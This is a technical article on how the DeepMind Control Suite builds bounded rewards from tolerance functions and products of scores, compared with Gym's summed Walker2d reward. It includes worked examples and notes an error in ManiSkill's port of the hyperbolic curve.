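# Bounded tolerance-based rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

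## The Control Suite and the summed rewards it departs from

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated control tasks on which researchers test and compare learning programs. In each task, a program moves a simulated body, such as a pendulum, a robot arm or a two-legged walker, and at every step it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the body is doing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the suite in January 2018. At the time, much of the work on simulated bodies used the walking, hopping and running tasks of OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments that OpenAI had published in 2016. Those tasks use a summed reward, which adds up terms such as forward speed and a bonus for not having fallen, and has no fixed maximum. The Control Suite uses a bounded reward, which in nearly every task stays between 0 and 1. It is built mainly from a tolerance function,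 which returns 1 when a quantity such as height or speed lies inside a target interval and a smaller value when it lies outside.

### Reinforcement learning for simulated bodies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment in discrete steps. At each step, it receives an observation of the environment's state, which for a simulated body means the positions and velocities of its parts. It then chooses an action, usually a short list of numbers that set the torque (turning force) at each joint. A physics simulator computes how the body moves over the next fraction of a second, and the environment returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. The Control Suite and the Gym locomotion tasks both use the MuJoCo simulator.

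A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, the agent's goal is to maximise its cumulative reward, called the return. The agent gets no other statement of the task, so a designer who wants a walker to walk has to write a reward formula that favours walking.

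Training proceeds in episodes, each running from a starting state to a stop. An episode terminates when the body reaches a state after which it can earn no more reward, such as a fall that ends the attempt under the task's rules. An episode is truncated when it reaches its time limit, although the task could have continued.

Researchers usually report the plain sum of rewards over an episode. Inside the agent, though, the quantity to maximise is normally a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

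r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now, and an endless series of rewards of 1 has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Many agents contain a critic, which estimates the expected discounted return from a given state or from a given action in that state. With a critic, the agent can judge an action without waiting for the episode to end. The critic learns its estimates from the rewards, so the size and spread of the rewards directly affect what it learns.

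### What the suite contains

The suite is part of *dm_control*, a larger software package that DeepMind still maintains, now at version 1.0.49. The suite's tasks are grouped into domains. A domain is a physical model, such as a pole hinged to a cart, and a task adds a starting position and a reward. In the cart-and-pole domain, for example, the balance task starts with the pole near upright, while the swing-up task starts with it hanging down. A few domains, however, include more than one model. The swimmer domain has one task for a chain with 5 joints and another for a chain with 14.

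EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Suite*, a catalogue from a library for running many environments in parallel, covers all 51 tasks in the 19 domains of version 1.0.38. Some are classic balance problems, such as swinging up a pendulum or keeping a pole from tipping over. In others, an arm or a finger has to reach a target, turn an object, stack boxes or catch a ball in a cup. The largest group is locomotion, with a cheetah, a hopper, a walker, several humanoids, swimming bodies and four-legged ones. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. The pendulum takes a single number as its action, the dog takes 38, and the most detailed humanoid takes 56.

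The set has also grown since 2018. DeepMind (2020) announced the quadruped and dog domains in June of that year. The quadruped's tasks include escaping over rough terrain and dribbling a ball, and the dog has to fetch a ball and grasp it precisely with its mouth. An average over the Control Suite from 2018 may therefore cover different tasks from one computed today.

### A summed reward: Walker2d

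Walker2d is a typical Gym locomotion task and has a close counterpart in the Control Suite's walker domain. Its body is a torso on two legs, confined to a vertical plane, with six joints to drive. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation, now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, and the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page gives the current formula:

reward = healthy bonus + forward reward − control cost

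The healthy bonus is 1 for every step in which the walker has not fallen. The forward reward is the walker's speed to the right in metres per second, multiplied by a weight of 1. The control cost is 0.001 times the sum of the squares of the six actions. Each action lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost never exceeds 0.006.

In this task, a fall means that the torso's height has left the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, or that the torso has tilted more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. The episode also ends if the simulation produces a non-finite value. Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps.

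A walker that stands still, holding itself up with every joint at half torque, has a speed of 0 and a control cost of 0.001 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.0015, so it earns 1 + 0 − 0.0015 = 0.9985 for the step. With every joint at full torque, it earns 1 + 3 − 0.006 = 3.994 if it runs at 3 metres per second and 6.994 if it runs at 6. If it runs backwards at 3 metres per second, it earns −2.006 per step for as long as its body stays up.

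Over a whole episode the forward rewards reduce to something simple. One step lasts 0.008 seconds, and the speed in each step is the distance covered in that step divided by 0.008. When these speeds are added up, the intermediate positions cancel and only the total distance remains, divided by 0.008, which is the same as multiplying it by 125. For a walker that stays up for all 1,000 steps, the return is therefore

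1,000 + 125 × (metres travelled) − control costs,

and the control costs come to at most 6. The episode lasts 8 simulated seconds. A walker that holds 3 metres per second throughout covers 24 metres and collects 3,994.

The formula sets no upper limit on the total. Each extra metre adds another 125 points, so the total is limited only by how far this body, with these joints and this friction, can travel in 8 seconds. Researchers can't determine that distance from the reward. They learn about it only by training better agents, and the best score so far doesn't prove that a higher one is impossible. The lack of a limit is deliberate. For the Humanoid, a related task, the Farama Foundation describes the goal as walking forward "as fast as possible without falling over", without giving a target speed.

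The Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* page, on a variant that reports speed and control cost as two separate rewards, gives both a range of minus infinity to infinity. This range fits the speed formula, but it is wider than necessary for the control cost because the actions are bounded.

The reward also depends on settings unrelated to the quality of the gait. Users can change the weights, and with a forward weight of 2 the run at 3 metres per second earns 6.994 per step instead of 3.994. In versions 2 to 4 of the environment, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, and the Farama Foundation notes that the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. Version 5 also fixed an error that gave a walker the healthy bonus even in a step that left it unhealthy. Where a fall ends the episode, that fix changes the total by only one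 point, but the change in friction could affect every stride.

### The Control Suite's conventions and their exceptions

The Control Suite fixes the range of the reward, the length of the episode and the conditions under which an episode may stop. Set against Walker2d's default settings, the conventions look like this:

| | Walker2d | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in one step | Speed plus 1, minus a small control cost; no fixed maximum | Between 0 and 1 |
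| Length of an episode | Up to 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Early end | When the walker falls | None |
| Return over an episode | No fixed maximum | Between 0 and 1,000 |

Control Suite walker episodes and Walker2d episodes have the same limit of 1,000 steps. A Control Suite walker that falls over stays in the episode and can keep earning reward for its posture and speed until the limit. In Walker2d, a fall ends the episode and the agent loses all later reward, which gives it an added incentive to stay upright.

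The same return can therefore mean different things in the two schemes. In the Control Suite, a return of 1,000 is a perfect score, which an agent can reach only by earning the full reward in every step. In Walker2d, the walker that stands still at half torque collects 998.5 over an episode. The walker that runs at 3 metres per second collects exactly as much in its first 250 steps, so if it falls at that point, its return is close to that of the walker that stood still.

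One domain breaks all of the conventions. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a textbook problem of control theory in which the controller has to bring a system to rest at a target while spending little effort. In the suite the system is a row of bodies on springs, with motors on only some of them. The source code in dm_control (2017) computes the reward as

1 − (½‖x‖² + 0.1 × ½‖u‖²),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared positions and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared control forces. The maximum is 1, which the system earns at the target with the motors off. Episodes start at a distance of √2 from the target, where the position cost is exactly 1 and the reward, with no force applied, is 0. Below that there is no floor. A single force of 10, with the bodies at the target, costs 5 and brings the reward down to −4, and far larger forces are possible: EnvPool lists an action range of plus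 or minus ten billion for this domain, where most others allow −1 to 1.

The LQR episode has no time limit by default either, although EnvPool stops its version after 1,000 steps. The episode ends when positions and velocities are nearly zero, with a discount of 0 to mark that no further reward will come. The dm_control code also has a separate evaluation score, not used in learning, which is 1 when the system is within 0.01 of rest at the target and 0 otherwise. That score would fit the range of the other tasks, but the reward does not, so one bad LQR run could dominate an average over the whole suite.

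The tasks with sparse rewards are a milder exception. A sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so it stays within the range from 0 to 1 but never takes intermediate values. Three tasks have "sparse" in their names: the sparse versions of cart-and-pole balance, cart-and-pole swing-up, and swing-up for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links. Each also has an ordinary version with intermediate rewards. An agent on a sparse task gets no reward for coming closer to the goal, so until it reaches the goal region by chance, it cannot tell which actions are better.

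DeepMind's researchers gave two aims for this uniform structure when they released the suite. The first was to make learning curves, which plot an agent's return against its amount of training, easier to interpret. With returns between 0 and 1,000, all the curves can share one vertical axis, and a reader who has never seen the task can tell how far an agent is from the maximum. The second was to allow measures of performance across the whole suite, such as an agent's average return over all tasks. With summed rewards, the task that produces the largest numbers would dominate this average. A shared scale prevents that, but 500 points on the pendulum and 500 points on the dog may still not be comparable achievements. That depends on how each task turns a physical quantity into a number between 0 and 1.

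## Scoring one quantity between 0 and 1

The tolerance function takes one measured number, such as the height of a torso in metres, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The dm_control source file describes it as a "soft indicator function". An ordinary indicator function returns 1 for numbers inside a chosen set and 0 for all others. The tolerance function can do the same, but it also lets a designer lower the score gradually outside the set, so that a torso slightly below its target height still scores above 0.

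### Bounds, margin and value at margin

The designer first chooses the lower and upper bounds of the target interval. Any number on or between them scores 1. Either bound may be infinite. For a walker that should stand at least 1.2 metres tall, the lower bound is 1.2 and the upper bound is infinity. The bounds may also be equal, which makes the target a single value, such as a speed of 0 for a body that should keep still.

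The margin determines the score outside the interval. With a margin of 0, every number outside scores 0, and the reward is sparse. In the suite's pendulum task, for example, the reward is 1 while the pole is within 30 degrees of the vertical and 0 otherwise, as Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepMind Control Suite*, the paper that introduced the suite. The cutoff is as sharp as computer arithmetic allows. One of dm_control's tests uses an interval from 0 to 1 and checks that a number about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ above 1 scores 0.

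With a positive margin, the function measures how far the number lies outside the nearest bound and divides that distance by the margin:

d = distance outside the interval / margin

A number exactly one margin away has d = 1, whatever its units. The function then applies a curve that falls from 1 at d = 0 to the value at margin, v, at d = 1.

By default, both bounds and the margin are 0, the curve is Gaussian and v is 0.1. If a designer passes in a speed and keeps these defaults, the reward is 1 only when the speed is exactly 0, which almost never happens in a moving body.

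### The eight curves

The source code offers eight curves. For each, the code multiplies d by a constant computed from v, so that the score is v at a distance of one margin. For the Gaussian, the constant is s = √(−2 ln v) and the score is exp(−½(ds)²). The exponent simplifies to d² ln v, so the score equals v raised to the power d².

The table gives the formula for each curve and its score at half a margin and at two margins, with v = 0.1. The functions cosh and tanh are the hyperbolic cosine and tangent, and arccosh and artanh are their inverses.

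| Curve | Score | d = 0.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | v^(d²) | 0.562 | 0.0001 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / cosh(d · arccosh(1/v)) | 0.426 | 0.005 |
| Long-tailed | 1 / (1 + (1/v − 1) · d²) | 0.308 | 0.027 |
| Reciprocal | 1 / (1 + (1/v − 1) · d) | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| Squared tanh | 1 − tanh²(d · artanh(√(1 − v))) | 0.481 | 0.003 |
| Cosine | ½ · (1 + cos(d · arccos(2v − 1))) | 0.658 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 − (1 − v) · d | 0.550 | 0 |
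| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − v) · d² | 0.775 | 0 |

Only the cosine, linear and quadratic curves reach exactly 0. With v = 0.1, the quadratic reaches it at d = 1.05, the linear at d = 1.11 and the cosine at d = 1.26. Beyond those distances the code returns 0, because the linear and quadratic formulas would otherwise go negative and the cosine would rise again. These three curves also accept v = 0, in which case they reach 0 exactly one margin from the interval.

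The other five only approach 0, so the code rejects v = 0 for them. For the Gaussian, this makes little practical difference. Its score at a distance of two margins is 0.0001, and one of the package's tests uses 0 as the expected value there, with a tolerance of 0.001.

The curves also differ for small misses. The linear and reciprocal curves fall at their steepest rate right from the bound, while the other six start with a slope of 0. With v = 0.1, a miss of one-twentieth of a margin lowers the score by 0.006 under the Gaussian, 0.045 under the linear curve and 0.31 under the reciprocal. The Gaussian would therefore give an agent little incentive to close the last small gap.

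The margin and v together set the width of the curve. Under the Gaussian, a margin of 0.6 metres with v = 0.1 gives the same curve as a margin of about 0.33 metres with v = 0.5, and similar pairs exist for the other seven curves. Having two parameters is still convenient, because "0.1 at a distance of 0.6 metres" is easier to picture than a scale constant. But readers need the margin, v and the name of the curve to know how strict the reward is.

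The function's documentation lists six of the eight curves, leaving out the quadratic and the reciprocal. OpenSim2Real, a project with its own balancing and hopping tasks, repeats this list and the original default settings in the documentation for its version of the function.

### A torso height, worked through

Suppose a designer wants a walker's torso at 1.2 metres or higher, and chooses a margin of 0.6 metres, the default v of 0.1 and the Gaussian curve. A torso at 0.9 metres is 0.3 metres short, so d = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the score is 0.1^0.25, or 0.56. At 0.6 metres, d = 1 and the score is 0.1. At 0.3 metres, d = 1.5 and the score is 0.1^2.25, or about 0.006.

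The slope of the curve tells the designer how much the score changes when the torso rises a little. For the Gaussian, the slope per metre is

2d · ln(1/v) · v^(d²) / margin.

The next table gives the scores under three curves with the same bounds, margin and v. The number in brackets is the slope, in score per metre of height.

| Torso height | Gaussian | Linear | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
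| 1.1 m | 0.94 (1.20) | 0.85 (1.50) | 0.80 (3.20) |
| 0.9 m | 0.56 (2.16) | 0.55 (1.50) | 0.31 (1.42) |
| 0.6 m | 0.10 (0.77) | 0.10 (1.50) | 0.10 (0.30) |
| 0.3 m | 0.006 (0.06) | 0 (0) | 0.05 (0.10) |

All three curves are flat inside the interval. Torso heights of 1.3 metres and 1.5 metres both score 1, so this score favours neither. Gym's Walker2d also has a flat region for height, because its healthy bonus is the same at every permitted height, but its reward for speed has no flat region.

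The Gaussian is almost flat again far below the bound. A walker that raises its torso by one centimetre gains about 0.022 from a height of 0.9 metres, but only about 0.0007 from 0.3 metres. The linear curve has a constant slope until it reaches 0 at a height of 0.53 metres. Below that height, raising the torso slightly doesn't change the score. The long-tailed curve always has some slope, though at 0.3 metres it is only about one and a half times the Gaussian's.

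The long tail's advantage grows with distance. At three margins from the interval, the long-tailed score is 0.012, while the Gaussian score is one in a billion. A long tail is therefore more useful for a target that may be many margins away than for a height, which can't fall below the floor. The reward for the suite's swimmer, which has to bring its nose to a target, uses this kind of curve. Tassa and colleagues describe the reward as falling off like a Lorentzian, a curve of the form 1/(1 + x²).

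### Choosing the bounds and the margin

The bounds define success, so a designer usually starts with the behaviour and looks for a number that separates doing it from not doing it. Hugging Face hosts a set of custom tasks built on dm_control in which one body has to take many poses. These tasks give full standing reward when the torso is more than 1.15 metres above the foot, and full movement reward above 1 metre per second for walking and 8 for running. The yoga poses use heights of 1.0 for standing, 0.75 for kneeling, 0.55 for sitting and 0.1 for lying down. According to a code comment, the yoga standing height is lower than the ordinary walker's 1.2.

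A designer can't always tell in advance which heights or speeds a simulated body can reach, and so may set a bound too low or too high. With a bound that is too low, the agent scores 1 early and gains nothing from further improvement. If the bound is beyond what the body can reach, no agent can score 1 or achieve a return of 1,000. Before the release, Tassa and colleagues ran several learning agents on every task and revised the designs. They excluded tasks that no agent had solved from the benchmark set.

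The margin depends on where the body is likely to be while it is still learning. With the same torso, the same lower bound of 1.2 metres and the Gaussian curve, three margins give very different scores:

| Torso height | Margin 0.2 m | Margin 0.6 m | Margin 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 m | 0.006 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 m | 0.000000001 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 m | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.006 | 0.81 |

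With the margin of 0.2 metres, a walker that lifts its torso from 0.3 to 0.6 metres has made real progress, but its score hardly changes. The reward is nearly as sparse as one with no margin, and an agent that starts on the ground may learn very slowly or not at all. With the margin of 3 metres, a walker lying at 0.3 metres for a full episode would collect about 813 of the 1,000 points if height were the whole reward. Standing up would add fewer than 200, and a reader of the scores could mistake a walker that never gets up for a fairly good one.

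For the Gaussian, we can calculate which margin gives the steepest slope at a particular distance. Let D be the distance outside the interval and u = D² · ln(1/v) / margin². The slope is (2/D) · u · e^(−u), which is largest at u = 1. The best margin by this measure is D · √ln(1/v), or about 1.5 times D when v = 0.1. For a torso at 0.3 metres, D is 0.9 and the margin comes to 1.37 metres. The slope there is 0.82 per metre, about thirteen times the slope with a margin of 0.6 metres. The drawback is that the torso scores 0.37 before it has risen at all. Because a designer wants more than a steep slope at the start, the formula is better as a rough check on a margin than as a rule for setting one.

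The designer can avoid this trade-off by using a linear curve with a margin that covers the whole range of interest. For example, the reward for the suite's cheetah, a two-legged runner, is its forward speed divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1 at 10 metres per second. A tolerance function gives the same reward with a lower bound of 10, an infinite upper bound, a margin of 10, v = 0 and the linear curve. At a speed s between 0 and 10, the distance outside the interval is 10 − s, so the score is 1 − (10 − s)/10 = s/10. The score stays at 1 for faster speeds and at 0 when the cheetah runs backwards, whereas Walker2d's speed term has no upper or lower limit.

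A single task may need several widths. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, from a separate library of simulated robot tasks, has examples for one human-like body:

- For standing, the lower bound is the full standing height of the head and the margin is a quarter of that height. Under the default Gaussian, a head at three quarters of the standing height scores 0.1 and a head at half of it scores 0.0001.
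- For moving, the margin equals the target speed, with the linear curve and v = 0, as in the cheetah's reward.
- For keeping still, both bounds are 0 and the margin is 2 metres per second, so a drift of 1 metre per second in either direction scores 0.56.
- For an upright torso, the lower bound is 0.9 and the margin is 1.9, with the linear curve. The measured quantity is the cosine of the tilt, which runs from 1 for upright to −1 for upside down, so the margin covers everything from a tilt of about 26 degrees to a complete inversion.

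The standing margin is narrower. When a humanoid lies with its head at a tenth of its standing height, the head is 3.6 margins from the bound and the Gaussian score is about 10⁻¹³. In that position, the score for an upright torso still changes as the torso tilts. Designers can therefore use one score to guide learning where another is nearly flat, though how well this works depends on how they combine the scores.

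### An error in the ManiSkill port

Programmers often copy the tolerance function into other libraries, and a copy can keep the name of a curve while changing its formula. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common* contains a version adapted from dm_control for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its Gaussian, linear and quadratic curves match the original. Its "hyperbolic" curve, as published, does not. The port computes the same constant, arccosh(1/v), which is 2.99 for v = 0.1, but then returns

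1 / (1 + exp(2.99 · d))

where the original returns

1 / cosh(2.99 · d).

The port's formula is a falling logistic function. When d is close to 0, the exponential is close to 1 and the score is about 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. At one margin, exp(2.99) is about 19.95 and the score is 1/20.95, or about 0.05. The original gives 1 and 0.1 at these two points.

| Position | Original | ManiSkill port |
|---|---|---|
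| On the bound | 1 | 1 |
| Just outside it | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half a margin away | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| One margin away | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Two margins away | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Outside the interval, the port returns between 41% and 50% of the original score. The jump at the bound may matter more than the lower values. In the torso example, a walker that sinks one millimetre below 1.2 metres would lose half its score, whereas with the original curve it would lose almost nothing. A designer who chose the curve for its smoothness would get a sudden step in the reward. Two experiments with the same bounds, margin, v and curve name would also use different rewards if they were run in different libraries.

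The error is easy to miss because every score still lies between 0 and 1 and still falls with distance. The dm_control package has a test that would catch it by checking the score at a distance of one margin on either side of the interval. The test covers all eight curves, with four intervals, four margins from 0.01 to 10,000 and three values of v. The port would fail because it gives 0.05 where the score should be 0.1.

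ManiSkill's documentation for the function also lists the long-tailed, cosine and squared-tanh curves as valid choices, but the code has no formula for any of them. This second fault is less harmful because requesting one of these curves with a positive margin raises an error. The hyperbolic curve raises no error, so anyone who uses a copied tolerance function should evaluate it just outside a bound and at one margin before training on it.

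## Combining several requirements in one reward

A running walker has to keep its torso high, keep it upright and move forward at speed, and each requirement can have its own score between 0 and 1. The agent learns from a single number, so the designer has to combine the scores. The Control Suite does this with averages and products, while the Gym locomotion tasks add their terms into an unbounded sum.

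### Averages, products and open-ended sums

Averaging or multiplying scores between 0 and 1 keeps the reward in that range. A weighted average, with positive weights that add up to 1, lies between its lowest and highest scores. A product of scores can't fall below 0, and it can't exceed its smallest factor, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never increases the result. Tassa and colleagues rely on this in the suite, where a designer can average some scores and multiply the result by others without rescaling.

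But the two operations reward different behaviour. The table compares them for a simplified task with a posture score, a speed score and a target speed of 8 metres per second. The last column adds the posture score to the raw speed, roughly as a summed reward would.

| Behaviour | Posture | Speed | Average | Product | Open-ended sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
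| Slides along the floor at 8 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Slides along the floor at 16 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| Half raised, moves at 4 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Runs upright at 8 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The average gives the first four behaviours the same score because good posture makes up for a lack of speed, and vice versa. The product requires both in the same step, so a body that stands for half the episode and slides for the other half would score 500 with the average and 0 with the product. With the open-ended sum, speed can outweigh everything else, and sliding at 16 metres per second scores highest in the table. Gym's Walker2d uses such a sum and relies on ending the episode at a fall to prevent sliding.

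Products also shrink as scores below 1 are added. If every score is 0.8, the product of two is 0.64, of four 0.41 and of eight 0.17, while the average stays at 0.8. *3D Humanoid Robot*, a page from MotrixLab, a library that re-implements some of the suite's tasks, describes a reward that multiplies scores for posture, speed, energy and gait. The gait score is itself a product of five others, which brings the total to eight. If all eight are 0.9, the reward is 0.43.

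A designer can also take the larger of two scores, which rewards either of two behaviours and again stays in range. In the custom cheetah code hosted on Hugging Face, the flipping task takes the larger of a forward and a backward score. The code multiplies by True for forward and False for backward, which Python treats as 1 and 0, so a backward flip always scores 0. The matching walker task rewards both directions because it uses a positive and a negative target speed.

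### The formulas for four bodies

The cheetah's run task has only one requirement, speed. Its reward increases linearly with speed up to 10 metres per second, with no term for posture or effort.

The walker's stand, walk and run tasks share one formula. In the dm_control source it has these parts:

- height = tolerance of the torso's height, with a lower bound of 1.2 metres, a margin of 0.6 and the default Gaussian curve
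- upright = (1 + cosine of the torso's tilt) / 2
- posture = (3 × height + upright) / 4
- move = tolerance of the forward speed, with a lower bound at the target speed, a margin of half that speed, a value at margin of 0.5 and the linear curve
- reward = posture × (5 × move + 1) / 6

The target speed is 1 metre per second for walking and 8 for running. For standing, the reward is the posture score alone.

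The settings for movement differ from the cheetah's but produce the same kind of line. The score is 0.5 at half the target speed and falls linearly to 0 at a standstill. Between a standstill and the target speed, move is the speed divided by the target speed.

The posture score is a weighted average in which height counts three times as much as uprightness. Neither requirement is strict. In the walker model that Hugging Face hosts with its custom tasks, the centre of the torso is 1.3 metres high when the legs are straight, so the walker can bend its knees and sink 10 centimetres before the height score drops. A forward lean of 30 degrees lowers the upright score to 0.93 but the posture score only to 0.98.

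Because the posture score is an average, a walker can earn part of it without standing. If the walker sits on the floor with its torso vertical, the torso's centre is 0.37 metres up, so the height score is 0.012 and the upright score is 1. The posture score is then 0.26, which gives 259 points over an episode of the stand task. Multiplying the height and upright scores would have given 12 points.

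The humanoid multiplies nearly everything. ManiSkill copies its terms from dm_control, apart from some changes to the walk and run tasks. The height and upright scores are the ones given earlier for ManiSkill's human-like body, with a standing height of 1.4 metres for the head. Two further terms measure effort:

- control = the average of 1 − u² over all the joints, where u is the action at a joint, from −1 to 1
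- small control = (4 + control) / 5

The stand task multiplies the scores for small control, height and upright by a score for keeping still. In dm_control, the walk and run tasks instead multiply those three scores by (5 × move + 1) / 6, where move is the horizontal speed, in any direction, divided by a target of 1 metre per second for walking and 10 for running.

The score for keeping still depends on the direction of drift as well as its speed. The code scores the velocity along each of the two horizontal axes and averages the two scores, which lets stillness on one axis make up for any amount of movement on the other. A humanoid that drifts at 2 metres per second, which is one full margin, gets (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 if it moves along one axis and 0.32 if it moves diagonally. At 10 metres per second, it gets 0.5 along an axis and practically 0 on the diagonal. A humanoid probably can't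 exploit this while holding its head up, but multiplying the two scores would have removed the difference between directions.

The hopper, a one-legged body, has the strictest formula. In the dm_control source, its hop reward is

standing × hopping,

where standing is 1 if the torso is between 0.6 and 2 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise, with no margin. The hopping score is the forward speed divided by a target of 2 metres per second, up to a maximum of 1. A crouching hopper earns nothing at any speed, and an upright one earns nothing until it moves forward. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot* keeps the target speed of 2 but adds several terms together, including ones for the knee and for contact with the ground. Gym's Hopper, as the Farama Foundation describes it, uses the same kind of sum as Walker2d, so standing still already pays.

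### The reward for standing still

The factor (5 × move + 1) / 6 equals 1/6 at a standstill and 1 at the target speed. One sixth of the reward therefore depends on posture alone, and the other five sixths require movement as well. This is how the walker's run task scores five kinds of behaviour, each held for a whole episode:

| Behaviour | Posture | Move | Reward per step | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
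| Lies flat and still | 0.125 | 0 | 0.021 | 21 |
| Slides flat at 8 m/s | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 125 |
| Stands still | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 167 |
| Runs upright at 4 m/s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 583 |
| Runs upright at 8 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The figures for lying flat put the centre of the torso 7 centimetres above the floor, which is the torso's radius in the model. The height score there is 0.0003, so nearly all of the posture score comes from the upright term, which is 0.5 for a horizontal torso.

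The floor of one sixth rewards the agent for standing up before it can run. A walker that gets up from the ground gains 146 points over a full episode, even if it never takes a step. Without the floor, the factor would be move alone, and a motionless walker would earn 0 whether lying or standing. The agent would have to discover standing and moving together, as it does in the hopper's task.

A higher floor would make standing up more attractive, but it would also leave less to gain from running. ManiSkill's walk task has a higher floor. It drops the factor of (5 × move + 1) / 6 and averages the product of the other terms with a constant 1, so a humanoid that stands still earns 0.5 per step, compared with at most 0.167 in the suite's version. ManiSkill also ends the episode when the torso's height leaves a permitted range, which stops a fallen humanoid from receiving the constant.

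The same gait can earn very different totals depending on the target speed. A walker that moves upright at 1 metre per second gets 1,000 points in the walk task and 271 in the run task. MotrixLab's *2D Walker Robot* sets the running target at 5 metres per second instead of 8 and lists 4 to 5 metres per second as the expected result of training. In the suite's run task, an upright walker would earn 583 to 688 points at those speeds.

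The movement factor can also cause trouble in a standing task. The dm_control code leaves it out when the target speed is 0, but the code for a two-legged stickman hosted on Hugging Face keeps it. The margin is half the target speed, so it is also 0 in this case. The move score is then 1 when the body is still or moving forward and 0 when it moves backward at any speed. If a stickman with perfect posture swayed gently and moved backward in half of its steps, its reward would alternate between 1 and 0.167, and it would collect about 583 points instead of 1,000.

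### The size of the effort term

The humanoid's control score is 1 when all the joints are idle, 0.75 when every joint is at half torque and 0 when every joint is at full torque. Multiplying the rest of the reward by this score directly would give a humanoid at full torque nothing, however well it ran. The reward uses (4 + control) / 5 instead, which changes the three values to 1, 0.95 and 0.8, so using more torque can reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

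This is still far more than in Walker2d, where the control penalty is at most 0.006 per step against a healthy bonus of 1. Walker2d also subtracts the same amount for the same actions whether the walker is running well or about to fall, whereas the humanoid's penalty is a fraction of its current reward. A humanoid on the ground has a reward close to 0, so it loses almost nothing however hard it moves its joints. That may help with exploration, since a fixed penalty for effort could teach an unskilled agent to do nothing.

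Because the penalty is proportional, the same effort also loses more reward when performance is higher. Going from half torque to full torque lowers the small-control factor from 0.95 to 0.8, so the humanoid has to raise its movement factor by about 19% to keep the same reward. In the run task, this requires a gain of 0.4 metres per second from a standstill, but 1.3 metres per second when the humanoid is already moving at 5 metres per second.

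The walker's three tasks, the cheetah's run and the hopper's hop have no effort term, so their agents can use full torque throughout. This may produce gaits that look nothing like an animal's.

### How a product changes the slopes

An agent improves by finding changes that raise its reward, so it matters how much the reward rises when the body does slightly better on one requirement. For a product of three scores a, b and c, where the quantity x affects only a, the slope is

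change in reward per unit of x = (slope of a) × b × c.

When the reward is a product of scores, its slope with respect to x is the slope of the score a(x) times the values of the other scores. If one of those values is close to 0, improving x barely increases the reward. In a weighted sum, the slope is the weight of a times the slope of a, regardless of the other terms.

For the walker's run task, the slope for speed below the target is

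posture × 5 / (6 × 8) = 0.104 × posture.

An upright walker gains 0.104 per step for each additional metre per second, while a walker lying flat gains 0.013, an eighth as much. The reward for height similarly depends on speed. For an upright torso at 0.9 metres, the height score has a slope of 2.16 per metre, which the formula multiplies by 3/4 and by the movement factor. The reward therefore rises with height at a rate of 0.27 per metre when the walker is at a standstill and 1.62 per metre when it moves at 8 metres per second. Multiplying the terms makes speed more valuable once the walker is upright and good posture more valuable as it goes faster.

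The drawback of multiplying the scores appears when the humanoid lies on the ground. Its upright score has a steady slope of 0.53 per unit of cosine, which could guide the agent towards lifting its torso. But the height score is about 10⁻¹³ in that position, and multiplying the slope by it removes this guidance. The walker's reward preserves the guidance by averaging the scores. In the stand task, a walker that raises its torso from horizontal to vertical gains 0.125 per step from the upright term, even if the height score stays at 0.

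The custom walker poses hosted by Hugging Face include both designs. In the one-foot pose, the reward multiplies a score for standing, a score for a raised foot and a score for a lowered foot. A walker standing with both feet on the floor gets 0.0006. In the high-kick pose, the reward multiplies the standing score by an average of the two foot scores, with the raised foot counting three times as much. The same stance earns 0.25, so the agent is rewarded for standing up and can learn the kick from there. However, this design is less strict, since an agent that never kicks can still collect 250 points.

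### Products or weighted sums

The main argument for multiplying reward terms is that a product expresses requirements that must all hold. Running requires both an upright body and forward speed, and no amount of speed should make up for lying down. In the walker's run task, sliding at full speed while lying flat earns less than standing still. A weighted sum can achieve this only if the designer caps the speed term, makes the posture weight large enough, or ends the episode when the walker falls.

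Weighted sums also need weights that convert between units. Menlo's *Reinforcement learning reward design* lists reward weights for the humanoid robot Asimov, including +1.0 for following the commanded forward speed, −5.0 for deviating from an upright orientation, −1.0 for abrupt changes of action and −0.0002 for torque. The largest of these is 25,000 times the smallest in magnitude, but how much each requirement matters also depends on the typical size of its term. In the suite, every term is already between 0 and 1. The designer still picks weights, such as 3 to 1 for height against uprightness or 5 to 1 for movement against the floor, but a reader can see from the formula how much each term can change the reward.

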